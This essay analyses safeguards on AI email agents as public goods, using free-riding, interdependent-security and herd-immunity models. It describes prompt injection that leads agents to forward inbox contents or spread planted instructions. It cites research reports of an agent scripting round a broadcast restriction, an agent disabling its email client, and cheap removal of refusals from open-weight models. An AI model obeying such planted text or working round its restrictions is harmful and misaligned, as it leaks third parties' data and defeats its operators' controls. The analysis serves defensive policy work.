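# AI Safeguards as Public Goods: Collective Action and the Comparison with Vaccination

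## Safeguards on AI systems and the idea of a public good

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions with tools, such as sending messages or running code. A town might have a few dozen small firms, including a bookkeeper, a joinery, a dental practice and a wholesaler, each running an agent that reads outside email and can reply. Anyone could write to these agents, including people who want to misuse them, and an agent could also cause harm without being attacked. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of such harm or misuse, whoever puts it in place.

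Some safeguards help only the firm that has them, while others also protect people who paid nothing for them. Economists expect people to buy too little of the second kind. Vaccination is the usual comparison, since it protects both the vaccinated person and the people she would otherwise have infected. If AI safeguards work the same way, firms left to their own judgment will probably adopt too few of them.

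The agents in this invented town are real products. Meta's Muse, which manages email among other things, drew millions of downloads within weeks of its release in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, followed the same month with agents called dots. In October, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced Duet, an agent for professionals and small business owners. Duet is so far available only as a preview with a waitlist, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026).

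### Who can install which safeguard

The developer trains the model, the operator runs a system built on it, and the user gives that system its tasks. In the town, each firm is an operator and its staff are users; in a one-person firm, the same person is both. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides responsibility in much the same way, but it calls operators "deployers" and adds tool makers and the websites that agents visit.

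The attack that most worries this industry is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read. The Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Several safeguards are relevant to this kind of attack.

| Safeguard | What it does for the email agent | Who can install it |
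|---|---|---|
| Model training | Makes the model likelier to treat instructions in outside mail as mere text | Developer |
| Input filter | Scans incoming mail for planted instructions | Developer or operator |
| Limited permissions | Closes off parts of the inbox, or allows mail only to approved addresses | Developer or operator; often the user too |
| Human approval | Holds a message until a person agrees to send it | Developer or operator can require it; the user has to do the reading |
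| Updates | Replace a model, filter or program after somebody finds a weakness | Developer for a hosted product; operator for software the firm runs itself |
| Monitoring | Logs the agent's actions and flags odd ones | Developer or operator |

How much of this the firm must do depends heavily on the product. For Duet, Anthropic supplies the defences against planted instructions, an automatic check on the agent's actions and another on each message for leaks of sensitive information. Mint's *Meet Claude Duet* adds that the user must approve messages before they are sent, and that the agent will not move money between accounts even with approval. This leaves a shop owner few safety decisions to get wrong. Dots are an intermediate case. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before the agents act, alongside "Custom Rules" that users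 write for themselves. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests a rule that the agent may draft emails but never send them until the user has approved the wording and recipients.

OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own machines with a model of their choice, is at the far end. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used it to set up agents with their own email accounts, and twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to break them. The team set the agents' permissions, which they deliberately made very broad, and had to upgrade the software themselves partway through. A firm that runs agents this way controls nearly every safeguard except the model's training.

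These safeguards also differ in reliability. A classifier, a model that sorts messages into suspicious and harmless, catches only some attacks. A hard limit on where the agent can send mail does not depend on the model recognising an attack, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends against relying on detection alone. A rule typed into the prompt is weaker than either. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, concludes that such instructions do not reliably enforce anything. One participant described an agent that wrote scripts for nearly an hour until it found a way round a restriction on broadcasting messages.

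### Private costs, shared benefits

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. If the bookkeeper's agent forwards a client's tax records to a thief, the client suffers a loss that the bookkeeper had little reason to consider when she chose not to use a filter. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms deploy AI, formalizes this. If *p* is the chance of a breach, *L* the firm's own loss from one, and *e* the outsiders' loss as a multiple of the firm's, then the firm considers an expected loss of *p·L*, while the expected loss to society is (1 + *e*)·*p·L*.

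Suppose a breach would cost the bookkeeper $50,000, and a filter cuts the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%. The filter is then worth $500 a year to her and, with *e* = 1, another $500 to everybody else. At $700 a year she turns it down, although it would prevent $1,000 of expected loss. At $400 a year she buys it for her own benefit, so the externality doesn't cause underuse. An externality alone therefore doesn't show that people use too few safeguards. The price must also fall between a safeguard's value to its owner and its total value to everyone.

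Much of the burden of safeguards is lost usefulness and time. The Frontier Model Forum repeats the common advice that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An email agent needs all three, so following the advice makes it worse at its job. If people have to approve each message instead, those with forty a day may well start clicking without reading. Professionals also trade safety for efficiency. "Everyone knows it is dangerous, but for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed," said a participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* That study covered teams building coding tools, and a dental receptionist using an email agent might be more careful, or just less aware of the danger.

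A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person's use does not diminish. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. It contrasts them with ocean fish stocks, which are open to all but where one fleet's catch leaves less for others, and satellite networks, which can serve many users but only those the owner admits. The bookkeeper's filter is not a public good, because the vendor can refuse anyone who does not pay. But many filters together might produce a public good, namely local email traffic with few compromised agents in it. Compromised agents are those that have taken up harmful instructions or goals from outside their proper task. The joinery benefits from having few of them in local traffic whether or not it has paid for a filter, and this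 does not reduce the benefit to the wholesaler.

Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. The joinery's owner may notice that all his correspondents filter their mail, conclude that little trouble will reach him through them, and decide not to pay for a filter subscription himself. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies and nations to behave the same way, and infer that markets may supply too little AI safety. They argue from theory and from parallels with climate and health, and did not measure anybody's behaviour. They also warn that framing safety as a collective responsibility, as they do, can dilute the accountability of the leading developers. This concern applies to the town too. If better training would fix most of the problem, telling joiners that they have a civic duty to filter email holds the developer too little to account.

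A collective-action problem arises when each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. The $700 filter creates such a problem if the outsiders' losses all fall on other firms in the town. If every firm buys a filter, each gains $500 from its own and on average $500 from the others', so it comes out $300 ahead. But any single firm does better by cancelling its purchase, since it saves $700 and gives up only $500. All the firms reason this way, so none of them buys a filter.

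Many problems that need joint action are easier than this one. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) distinguishes coordination problems, where individual and collective interests mostly align, from problems where they diverge. Agreeing on a common label for mail written by agents would be a coordination problem, because once most firms use one label, nobody gains by inventing another. Paying for filters is harder because the interests diverge, at least if real costs and benefits resemble those in the invented example.

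### Vaccination as the standard case

Vaccination has both private and public benefits. A measles vaccine protects the child who receives it and removes one route by which the virus could reach a baby too young for the vaccine or a patient whose immune system cannot respond to it. A population has herd immunity when enough people are immune that each case infects, on average, fewer than one other person. Outbreaks then die out, and people without immunity are fairly safe. The number of people who must be immune depends on how contagious the disease is, and epidemic models provide a formula for it.

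Vaccination has a public benefit only if the disease passes from person to person and the vaccine makes that less likely. Tetanus doesn't meet the first condition because the bacteria get into wounds from soil, so vaccinated neighbours can't protect an unvaccinated gardener. A vaccine that eased symptoms but left people just as infectious wouldn't meet the second. Safeguards on AI agents can fall short in either way.

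### Where the harm lands

Some failures of AI agents harm only the person or firm using them. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked his Muse agent to sell some things online. He had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time", and the agent sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. He lost only his own privacy. In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its whole email client to keep a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. A joinery whose agent did this might lose a day's orders and would have every reason to prevent a repeat. Like a tetanus shot, a safeguard against such failures protects the user and provides essentially no public good.

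**It reaches a third party once.** A third party is somebody who neither runs nor uses the system, such as the client whose tax records the bookkeeper's agent gave away. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people responsible for them, describes the general pattern, in which outside content redirects a well-meaning operator's agent and the owner of another system sees the strange requests arrive. "Once" refers to the number of steps, not the number of victims. An agent that mails a fake invoice to two thousand addresses harms many people, but the harm ends there if nobody's agent sends the invoice on.

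Harm to third parties from a firm's AI system is an externality, which can be enough to make firms buy too few safeguards. But these safeguards are more like car brakes than measles vaccines. Pedestrians benefit when drivers maintain their brakes, but no share of well-maintained cars makes the remaining ones harmless. Similarly, each filter removes only its own firm's share of the damage. The remedies may also be simpler than for a contagious disease, because a client knows who her bookkeeper is and can insist on a safeguard in the contract, or sue. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* claims that AI breaches rarely stay inside the firm. If so, harm to third parties would be the normal case, but the paper assumes this in its model and gives no count of breaches.

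**The message spreads from agent to agent.** Suppose the planted text also includes an instruction to forward the message to every address the agent knows. Every agent that complies becomes a new sender. The bookkeeper's filter then also protects firms she has never written to, because it stops messages that would have reached them through her agent. This is the only one of the three cases that resembles contagion and in which something like herd immunity could arise.

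Ideas and practices can spread from one AI agent to another, at least in the laboratory. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) designed ideas and goals that induce an agent to pass them on, and got them to spread through small simulated groups. They judge the risk "real but currently limited", partly because a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it nearly immune. Shapira and colleagues saw unsafe practices pass between agents under looser conditions. A survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), treats those episodes as evidence that the channels between agents matter, but explicitly not as an estimate of how often anything spreads through them. Neither experiment involved businesses exchanging ordinary mail.

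One malicious email could cause all three kinds of harm, and a filter that blocked it would prevent them all. Other safeguards protect against some of these harms more than others. A cap of fifty outgoing messages a day would do little for the bookkeeper but might considerably slow the spread of a malicious instruction. If firms neglect any safeguards, they will probably be ones like this.

### What the evidence has to settle

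Whether the town has a problem that resembles vaccination is a question of fact that the definitions cannot settle. It depends partly on whether what the bookkeeper installs affects anyone else's safety. The effect may be very small, because the model's training might already stop nearly all planted instructions, or because most malicious mail might come straight from attackers and very little from neighbours' compromised agents.

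Other firms' choices also affect hers. Their filters might weaken her reason to buy one, because less trouble reaches her, and adoption would then tend to stall partway. Their filters might also strengthen her reason to buy, if attackers turn to whoever is still unprotected or if clients come to expect a filter from every firm they deal with. In that case, each purchase could encourage others.

The number of firms that must adopt a safeguard depends on how protection works. One unprotected agent might be enough to expose everyone to harm (economists call this "weakest link"), each additional filter might help a little ("total effort"), or one excellent safeguard might protect everyone ("best shot"). If the harm spreads, there may be a threshold of adoption beyond which unprotected firms are safe as well. If one developer can fix the weakness for every firm at once, few or no firms may need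 to act.

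## Economic models of shared protection

The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the total-effort, weakest-link and best-shot rules in 1983, and Varian applied them to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). City walls illustrate the three rules. Under total effort, a wall's strength depends on the combined work of all its builders, and under weakest link, it depends on the wall's lowest point. Under best shot, a city has several walls and its protection depends only on the highest.

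### Who does the work under each rule

In Varian's model, each party *i* chooses an amount of effort *xᵢ*, at a cost of *cᵢ* per unit. A function *F* combines the efforts by taking their sum, the lowest of them or the highest. *P(F)* is the chance that the system works, and *vᵢ* is what a working system is worth to party *i*. The party's expected payoff is then

*P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ*

Each unit of effort helps less than the one before. A party stops when its own gain from the next unit isn't worth the effort, ignoring the gains to everyone else.

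The first case is total effort. Suppose the wholesaler wants ten hours a month of filter upkeep done in the town and the bookkeeper wants six, whoever does them. If they start with five hours each, the bookkeeper has more than she wants, so she cuts back to one. The wholesaler then raises his hours to nine, so she stops and he does all ten. Varian finds that, in general, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does everything and the others free ride. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, find the same pattern for any number of users, with only the lowest-cost user investing.

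This extreme result depends on one party's hours perfectly replacing another's. The wholesaler can't filter the bookkeeper's mail, so real firms would probably share the work more evenly. The more robust finding is that total effort is too low, and that the shortfall grows with the size of the group. Suppose that *P* = 1 − e^(−*X*) for a total effort *X*, so that each unit removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, and that a working system is worth ten units of effort to each of 21 firms. A firm that considers only itself stops when the chance of failure has fallen to 1 in 10. A planner who counted all 21 firms' gains would continue until the chance was 1 in 210.

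Under the weakest-link rule, neither party can free ride on the other's effort. If the wholesaler would do ten hours and the bookkeeper six, he has no reason to do more than six, because her part would still fail first. Six hours each is a Nash equilibrium, a stable outcome in which neither gains by changing their hours alone. But three hours each is also stable, and so is zero. Varian considers the best of these outcomes the likely one, since both parties prefer it, and it is the only one left if they act in turn and can see each other's choices. That seems plausible for two firms that talk to each other, but less plausible for 21 firms that don't.

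When protection depends on the weakest link and all firms are identical, the best stable outcome is also the best for society, however many firms there are. Underinvestment comes from differences between firms. The firm with the least to gain or the highest costs sets the level of protection for everyone, and the others have no reason to invest more.

Under best shot, one party does all the work. This is mostly efficient, because only the largest effort counts. The provider still does too little, since it ignores the benefit to others. In Varian's model, if two parties value the result about equally, the one that moves first can do nothing and leave the work to the other.

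| Rule | AI safeguard that roughly fits | Who invests too little |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Many operators filter their agents' messages | Nearly everyone; those with most to gain do most of the work |
| Weakest link | Every operator of an open-weight model keeps its refusals in place | Whoever gains least from the safeguard |
| Best shot | One team finds and publishes a fix | The team that finds it, because most of the benefit goes to others |

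An open-weight model has published parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. Its developer may have trained it to refuse requests for help with fraud, but an operator can retrain a copy to comply. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this relatively easy and cheap, and give an example that required hundreds of dollars and consumer-grade computing. If that operator shares the altered copy, a determined fraudster can use it to defraud people, no matter how many other operators left their copies unaltered.

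The usual optimism about weakest-link problems does not apply when someone can remove a model's safeguards. In Varian's model, every party wants the system to work, at least a little, whereas a person who removes a safeguard wants it gone. A campaign among responsible operators will not change that person's aim. Protection depends instead on the developer's decisions about whether to publish the parameters and what the published model can do. Intact copies still offer some protection, because a casual misuser may not bother to look for an altered one.

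Finding a fix for a known weakness is a best-shot problem, since the town needs only one good discovery. Installing it is a total-effort or weakest-link problem, at least for firms that run OpenClaw and must each update it themselves. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same three rules to countries. They treat shared safety standards as a total-effort problem, basic monitoring in every jurisdiction as a weakest-link problem, and research breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) as best-shot problems.

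### Interdependent security

The three rules do not account for whether a safeguard protects its owner from neighbours as well as from outside attackers, which matters a great deal for email agents. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this distinction, with airline baggage as its main example. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but at the time nearly all airlines loaded bags transferred from other carriers without screening them again. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was checked in at Malta and reached the plane through Frankfurt and London.

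In one of their examples, two airlines each decide whether to screen bags, at a cost of 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb it checked in itself. If the other airline screens, screening is worth 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is a 10% chance that a bomb will arrive by transfer and cause the loss anyway, so screening is worth only 200 × 0.9 = 180, which is less than it costs. Each airline therefore screens only if it expects the other to.

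The general rule is that a firm adopts the safeguard if

*c* < *p*·(*L* − *X*)

where *c* is the safeguard's cost, *p* the chance of a direct compromise, *L* the loss and *X* the expected loss that reaches the firm from others even if it has the safeguard. For a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others, Kunreuther and Heal give

*X* = [1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*]·*L*

where *m* is the number of other firms without the safeguard and *q* is the chance that any one of them passes a compromise to a given firm. Substituting this into the rule makes the safeguard worth *p*·*L*·(1 − *q*)^*m*. It loses value with every unprotected neighbour.

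### A filter that trusts known senders

Suppose 21 firms in the town all write to one another. A compromise costs a firm $1,000, and a firm can lose this only once. Without a safeguard, each firm has a 0.10 chance of being compromised directly by an outside attacker and a 0.05 chance of passing a compromise on to any given other firm. These numbers are invented, and only the pattern they produce matters.

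Safeguard A is a filter that scans mail from strangers but lets mail from regular correspondents through unscanned. It stops all direct compromise but none that comes from a neighbour's agent. What is it worth to the bookkeeper?

- If all 20 other firms have it, nothing can reach her through them, and it is worth 0.10 × $1,000 = $100.
- If none of them has it, her chance of escaping all 20 is 0.95²⁰ = 0.358. The filter is then worth 0.10 × $1,000 × 0.358, or about $36.

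At a price of $60, she buys if everybody else does and declines if nobody else does. Since the firms are identical, the same is true for each of them, so both "all adopt" and "none adopts" are stable. Choices like these are strategic complements, meaning that each firm has more reason to adopt when others do.

If all firms adopt the filter, each pays $60 and loses nothing. If none does, each escapes harm with probability 0.9 × 0.358 = 0.323, which leaves an expected loss of $677. Even so, a firm has no financial reason to adopt alone, because it would pay $60 to reduce its expected loss by only $36.

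The town needs enough firms to buy the filter together. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, study the smallest group whose adoption would tip everyone else from the bad outcome to the good one, and show that getting this group to adopt is also the cheapest way to bring about that change. In the town, this group has eleven firms. If eleven commit, each of the remaining ten has nine unprotected neighbours, so the filter is worth $63 to each of them and they buy it. If only ten commit, the filter is worth $59.87 to each of the others, thirteen cents less than its price, so they don't buy it. A trade association could solve this by having each firm promise to buy only if ten others do.

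At a higher price, between $100 and $677, no firm wants to buy Safeguard A whatever the others do, even though they would all be better off if they all had it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as was the $700 filter in the earlier example. Conditional promises don't solve it unless somebody enforces them, because any firm would gain by breaking its promise. Kunreuther and Heal stress the difference between this case and the lower-price one because it determines whether firms need only reassurance or have to be compelled.

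### A filter that checks everyone

Safeguard B scans all mail, including messages from regular correspondents, and stops compromise from every source. It costs $300, perhaps because someone has to release the genuine orders it holds up.

A firm with B loses nothing. A firm without B that has *m* unprotected neighbours has an expected loss of $1,000 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95^*m*), so B would be worth that amount to it.

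| Other firms without the safeguard | Value of A to one firm | Value of B to one firm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $36 | $677 |
| 10 | $59.87 | $461 |
| 5 | $77 | $304 |
| 4 | $81 | $267 |
| 0 | $100 | $100 |

The value of B to a firm falls as others adopt it. If no firm has B, it is worth more than its $300 price, so some firms will buy it. They won't all buy it, because the last would be paying $300 to avoid a loss of $100. Adoption settles at 16 firms. Each of the 16 has five unprotected neighbours and would face an expected loss of $304 if it dropped out, which is more than the price of B. Each of the remaining five has four unprotected neighbours and would rather accept an expected loss of $267 than pay $300.

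Sixteen firms is too few, and the best number is 18. If a seventeenth firm bought the filter for $300, it would save itself $267 and the other four holdouts about $39 each, for a total benefit of $421. An eighteenth would produce about $350 of benefit, but a nineteenth only $273, which is less than the filter's price. The two missing firms are free riders in the ordinary sense. Choices like these are strategic substitutes, meaning that each firm's adoption weakens the others' reason to adopt. La (2017), in *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*, gives the example of malware that spreads by email, where each user's protection makes protection less valuable to her contacts. Vaccination is the best-known case of strategic substitutes, and Kunreuther and Heal contrast it with airline security.

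So "public good" covers two opposite problems, and a measure that helps with one can make the other worse. Suppose the town's business association tells everyone that most of their neighbours already have a filter. Hesitant firms will join if the filter is Safeguard A, but a few may decide they can do without it if it's Safeguard B. The two products could be the same software, differing only in the setting for whether it scans mail from known senders.

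At least with these numbers, the failure to coordinate also wastes far more than free riding, the problem people usually have in mind when they call safety a public good. When 16 firms have B, the town's total cost, including filters and expected losses, is about $6,135. With 18 it would be $5,963, so free riding wastes $171. With no filters at all, the total would be over $14,000. Being stuck without Safeguard A wastes nearly $13,000.

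### How much depends on the assumptions

At a price of $60, the trap with Safeguard A exists only if the filter is almost useless against mail from known senders. If the filter also stopped one in ten of the compromises that neighbours' agents would otherwise pass on, a firm adopting alone would get about $76 of protection instead of $36. It would then buy the filter, as would every other firm, and the bad outcome would disappear. Some safeguards do have this weakness, including any rule that lets an agent trust instructions from addresses on a list, but a scanner that reads every message probably doesn't.

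The number of firms that one compromised agent can affect matters just as much. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a bomb explodes only once, whereas a computer virus can damage every machine on the network. In their network model, the value of a safeguard like A approaches zero as the number of firms grows. With 101 firms instead of 21, it would be worth 59 cents to a lone adopter. In the airline version, each compromise can reach only one other firm. With 21 firms and the same 0.05 chance that a compromise is passed on at all, A would be worth about $95 even to a lone adopter, and every firm would buy it. A strict limit on how many messages an agent can send would move the town from the network case towards the airline case. This could solve the coordination problem without firms having to coordinate on filters, though someone would still have to set the limit.

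The model makes three other simplifications that matter. It assumes that both safeguards stop everything they are meant to stop, which Naghizadeh and Liu object to in models of this type because no security technology protects perfectly. It also assumes that a compromise spreads only one step, from the firm that an outsider attacked to its neighbour, although a planted instruction might spread through several agents. Epidemic models handle such chains better. Finally, it holds the attacker's behaviour fixed. If thieves targeted the firms that still lacked a filter, those firms would face a higher chance of direct compromise as others adopted, giving them more reason to buy one. Safeguard B might then have fewer free riders.

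These models are useful for identifying what to measure, above all whether a safeguard works against known senders and how many others one compromised agent can reach. They don't show what real firms do. La doesn't claim that his model's quantitative findings will hold in practice, and the same caution applies to the 21-firm example.

### Developers as the ones who must adopt

Competing developers also decide how much to spend on protections that partly benefit others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can push developers to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. Testing a system, studying its effects and sometimes abandoning it are expensive. They also take time, which matters more if the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, for instance by locking in customers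 or hiring scarce researchers before its rivals do. A developer that takes six months for extra tests may lose the market to one that doesn't. Each developer might prefer that everyone tested, but still skip the tests because it expects the others to skip them.

The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many markets they may do better. Askell and colleagues say their paper is about the more pessimistic scenarios.

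Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: developers trust one another, gain a lot from shared caution, lose little if they are cautious alone, gain little by cheating, and all suffer if nobody is careful. The gain from cheating determines whether developers face the trap of Safeguard A or a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that drops Safeguard A when everyone else has it loses $40, so it has no temptation to do so. But if a developer could win the market by cutting its tests while its rivals kept theirs, it would be strongly tempted, and trust wouldn't be enough. The gain probably varies by safeguard, since cutting a six-month test could help a developer a lot in a race and cutting a two-day test would help little.

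Safety research creates the opposite incentive. When one developer publishes a better way to train models to ignore planted instructions, its rivals can use it for free and have less reason to do the work themselves. The same company can therefore be in a game of complements when it sets its testing budget, because it loses less by being cautious if its rivals are cautious too, and in a game of substitutes when it sets its research budget.

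### Safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues extend this reasoning to states. They describe a prisoner's dilemma in which a government may hesitate to spend on safety if it fears that a rival will put the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage. Strict rules in one country may also drive developers to countries with looser ones, so standards need broad participation to work.

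The paper's most hopeful idea is the economist Mancur Olson's "privileged group", in which some members gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever the others do. A great power with a large AI industry might set and enforce safety standards purely out of self-interest, and other countries would benefit. Similarly, a developer with hundreds of millions of users might pay for a fix that its competitors will copy, if the fix reduces its support costs and customer losses enough. According to the same paper, however, great powers acting on their own may still race each other.

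Sharing safety work faces two obstacles that sharing the town's filters doesn't. First, safety work often makes systems more capable. Better tools for understanding what happens inside a model can help people oversee it, but can also help someone build a more powerful one, so a government may be reluctant to share them with a rival. Second, if everyone expects companies to give away their safety advances, companies may invest less in making them. This is awkward for the whole approach, since calling something a public good is normally an argument for supplying more of it. Public funding for the research would avoid this second problem, but it would have to reach people who understand the leading models, many of whom work for the developers.

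Blomquist and colleagues also caution against negotiating international agreements on measures that a single organisation could carry out alone. Many email safeguards are of this kind. If one developer can make its agents ignore instructions hidden in email, protecting the bookkeeper doesn't require an international agreement.

### The dangerous valley

More safety can leave the public worse off, which Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley" problem. A developer won't release a very unsafe system, because an accident would ruin the developer too. It will release a very safe one, which does little harm. There is a range between these extremes where the system is safe enough for the developer to profit but not safe enough for everyone else.

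Suppose a developer would earn $100 million from releasing a system, and users would gain another $100 million beyond what they pay. A major accident would cost the developer $1 billion and other people $9 billion. At a 20% chance of an accident, the developer expects to lose $200 million, so it doesn't release the system. Better training cuts the chance to 5%, which lowers the developer's expected loss to $50 million, so it releases the system. But the total expected loss is $500 million, against total gains of $200 million. Society's expected outcome is therefore $300 million worse than if the training had failed and the system had stayed unreleased. The total gains exceed the total expected loss only if the chance of an accident is below 2%.

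The same thing could happen on a small scale. The bookkeeper might keep an agent away from her clients' tax records if she had no filter, but give it access to her whole inbox if she had a mediocre one. Guest and colleagues note that the problem applies to anyone who influences a decision to deploy. They relate it to risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety measure by accepting more of the remaining risk.

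This is an argument for changing who bears the cost of an accident, or who has the final say on release, while safety work continues. Guest and colleagues strongly support that work. They also suggest licences that would let a regulator block deployments riskier than society accepts. The valley also depends on the developer knowing roughly how risky its system is. A developer that underestimates the risk can release a system that is bad for everybody, including itself, and the remedy for that is better testing.

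### What already rewards safety

All of these arguments start from costs that fall on other people, but developers already bear some of those costs. In the standard economic account, as Askell and colleagues describe it, customers who can tell how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or buy something else. Accidents damage a company's reputation, injured people sue, and regulators respond with burdensome rules. A company that plans for the long term should take all this into account. Many people at these companies also care about what their products do. Askell and colleagues treat developers as pure profit-seekers only to analyse a bad case, and they warn that doing so can be self-fulfilling.

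This reply has some force for email agents. An agent that leaks its owner's correspondence is a bad product, and customers can say so without collective action. The defences that Anthropic supplies with Duet fit this account well because they protect paying customers.

These pressures are weaker where buyers can't judge what they are buying. A joiner can't inspect a neural network, and Askell and colleagues doubt that even sophisticated buyers will know much about the expected harm of advanced systems. The pressures are weaker still when the victim isn't a customer. The bookkeeper will complain if her agent leaks her files, but she may never learn that it also forwarded a malicious message to the dental practice.

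Liability could fill this gap if courts can establish what happened. Kunreuther and Heal doubt that courts can usually do this at reasonable cost, since investigators in the Pan Am case needed months of forensic work to trace one bag. Email leaves better records than luggage, but a firm that keeps no logs of its agent's actions may be unable to show which message caused the trouble. The right legal rule also depends on how protection combines. Varian finds that charging the whole loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply works under total effort. For planted instructions, that party may well be the developer. Under weakest link, this rule fails in general, and courts need a standard of due care under which only those who fall below it owe damages.

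Market structure may matter more than any of this. If a single developer supplies the agents of all 21 firms, the bookkeeper and the dentist are both its customers. When a compromise spreads from one to the other, the developer has a commercial reason to count losses that the first firm would ignore. Kunreuther and Heal make a similar point about insurance. A single insurer covering everybody would want every client protected, while separate insurers would each ignore the harm to the others' clients. Turning on Safeguard A for all 21 firms would cost the developer $1,260 and prevent over $14,000 in expected losses, and the developer could do so by default, without persuading anyone. If the firms buy from a dozen vendors instead, or run their own agents, each vendor captures only part of that benefit and the coordination problem returns.

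## Epidemic models and the vaccination decision

The 21-firm example allowed a compromise to spread only one step. Epidemic models include later steps and estimate how many firms must have a filter before firms without one are reasonably safe, at least from harms that spread from agent to agent.

### The herd immunity threshold

The basic reproduction number (R0) is the average number of new cases that one case causes when nobody is protected. Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in *Herd Immunity*, illustrate it with an R0 of 4. One case leads to four others, and those four lead to sixteen. If three quarters of the population is immune, three of the four people whom each case would have infected can't catch the disease. Each case then leads to only one more, so the number of cases stays level, and with more immunity it falls.

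In general, if a share *v* of the population is immune, each case leads to R0·(1 − *v*) new ones. This is less than 1 when

*v* > 1 − 1/R0

The right-hand side is the herd immunity threshold. With an R0 of 3, it is 67%.

Suppose a compromised agent in the town forwards a planted instruction to the other 20 firms and has a 0.15 chance of compromising each one that has no filter. R0 is then 20 × 0.15 = 3. If 14 of the 20 firms have a filter that stops everything, the expected number of new compromises is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, and the chain tends to die out, whereas with 13 filters the expected number is 1.05.

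Safeguard A, which lets through messages from regular correspondents, would create no herd immunity even if all 21 firms had it. An instruction that got into one firm by another route, such as a web page its agent had visited, would spread through the town as if there were no filters.

Crossing the threshold doesn't stop an outbreak at once. If each case leads to 0.9 others on average, a single introduction still produces about ten cases in a large population, compared with two if each case leads to 0.5 others. Extra coverage therefore remains useful past the threshold, and coverage below it is useful too. Newer vaccines against pneumococcal and *Haemophilus* infections stop people from carrying the bacteria in their noses as well as from falling ill. Fine and colleagues report that after these vaccines were introduced, between a third and two thirds of the total fall in disease in some populations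 was among people too old to have had them.

### Imperfect protection

Few safeguards stop everything. If efficacy is *E*, meaning that the safeguard stops a share *E* of harmful exposures, each case leads to R0·(1 − *E*·*v*) new ones. The coverage needed becomes

(1 − 1/R0) / *E*

| Efficacy | Coverage needed when R0 = 3 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 60% | No coverage is enough |

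At 60% efficacy, each case leads to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 others even if every firm has the filter. Signing up the last few holdouts therefore couldn't end the spread, and the effort would be better spent on improving the filter. India's effort to eliminate polio faced a similar problem because the standard oral vaccine gave low protection there. Fine and colleagues describe how the programme turned to repeated doses, as many as 20, and to single-strain vaccines.

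Efficacy in this formula covers transmission both to and from the protected party, so a check on outgoing mail can compensate for a weak filter. Suppose the filter stops 60% of incoming instructions, and the outgoing check stops half of what a compromised agent then tries to send. A firm with both contributes only 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% as much to the spread as an unprotected one. The combined efficacy is 80%, so 83% coverage is enough to end the spread, which neither measure could do alone even if every firm used it.

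The outgoing check does not benefit the firm that pays for it. Similarly, some proposed malaria vaccines would not reduce the recipient's own risk of malaria but would stop the parasite from developing in mosquitoes that bite her. Fine and colleagues describe these as potentially the first vaccines with no direct benefit to the recipient.

### What the threshold assumes

The simple formula assumes random mixing, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Real populations have clusters. If the children of parents who refuse vaccines play together, an outbreak can spread among them even when national coverage is well above the threshold. The same could happen if seven firms in one trade association all used the same unfiltered agent and mostly wrote to each other.

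The formula also assumes that all hosts are alike. Fine and colleagues describe a population with a high-risk group, in which each case infects five others in the group, and a low-risk group, in which each case infects one. R0 is 5, so the formula calls for 80% coverage. But the high-risk group causes all the growth, so vaccinating 80% of that group would be enough. Similarly, if the wholesaler's agent writes to everyone and the joinery's agent writes to three suppliers, the wholesaler's filter matters much more.

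A third assumption is that the pathogen doesn't change. An attacker who rewords a planted instruction might cut the filters' efficacy from 90% to 60% in an afternoon, and coverage that had been sufficient would then be too low.

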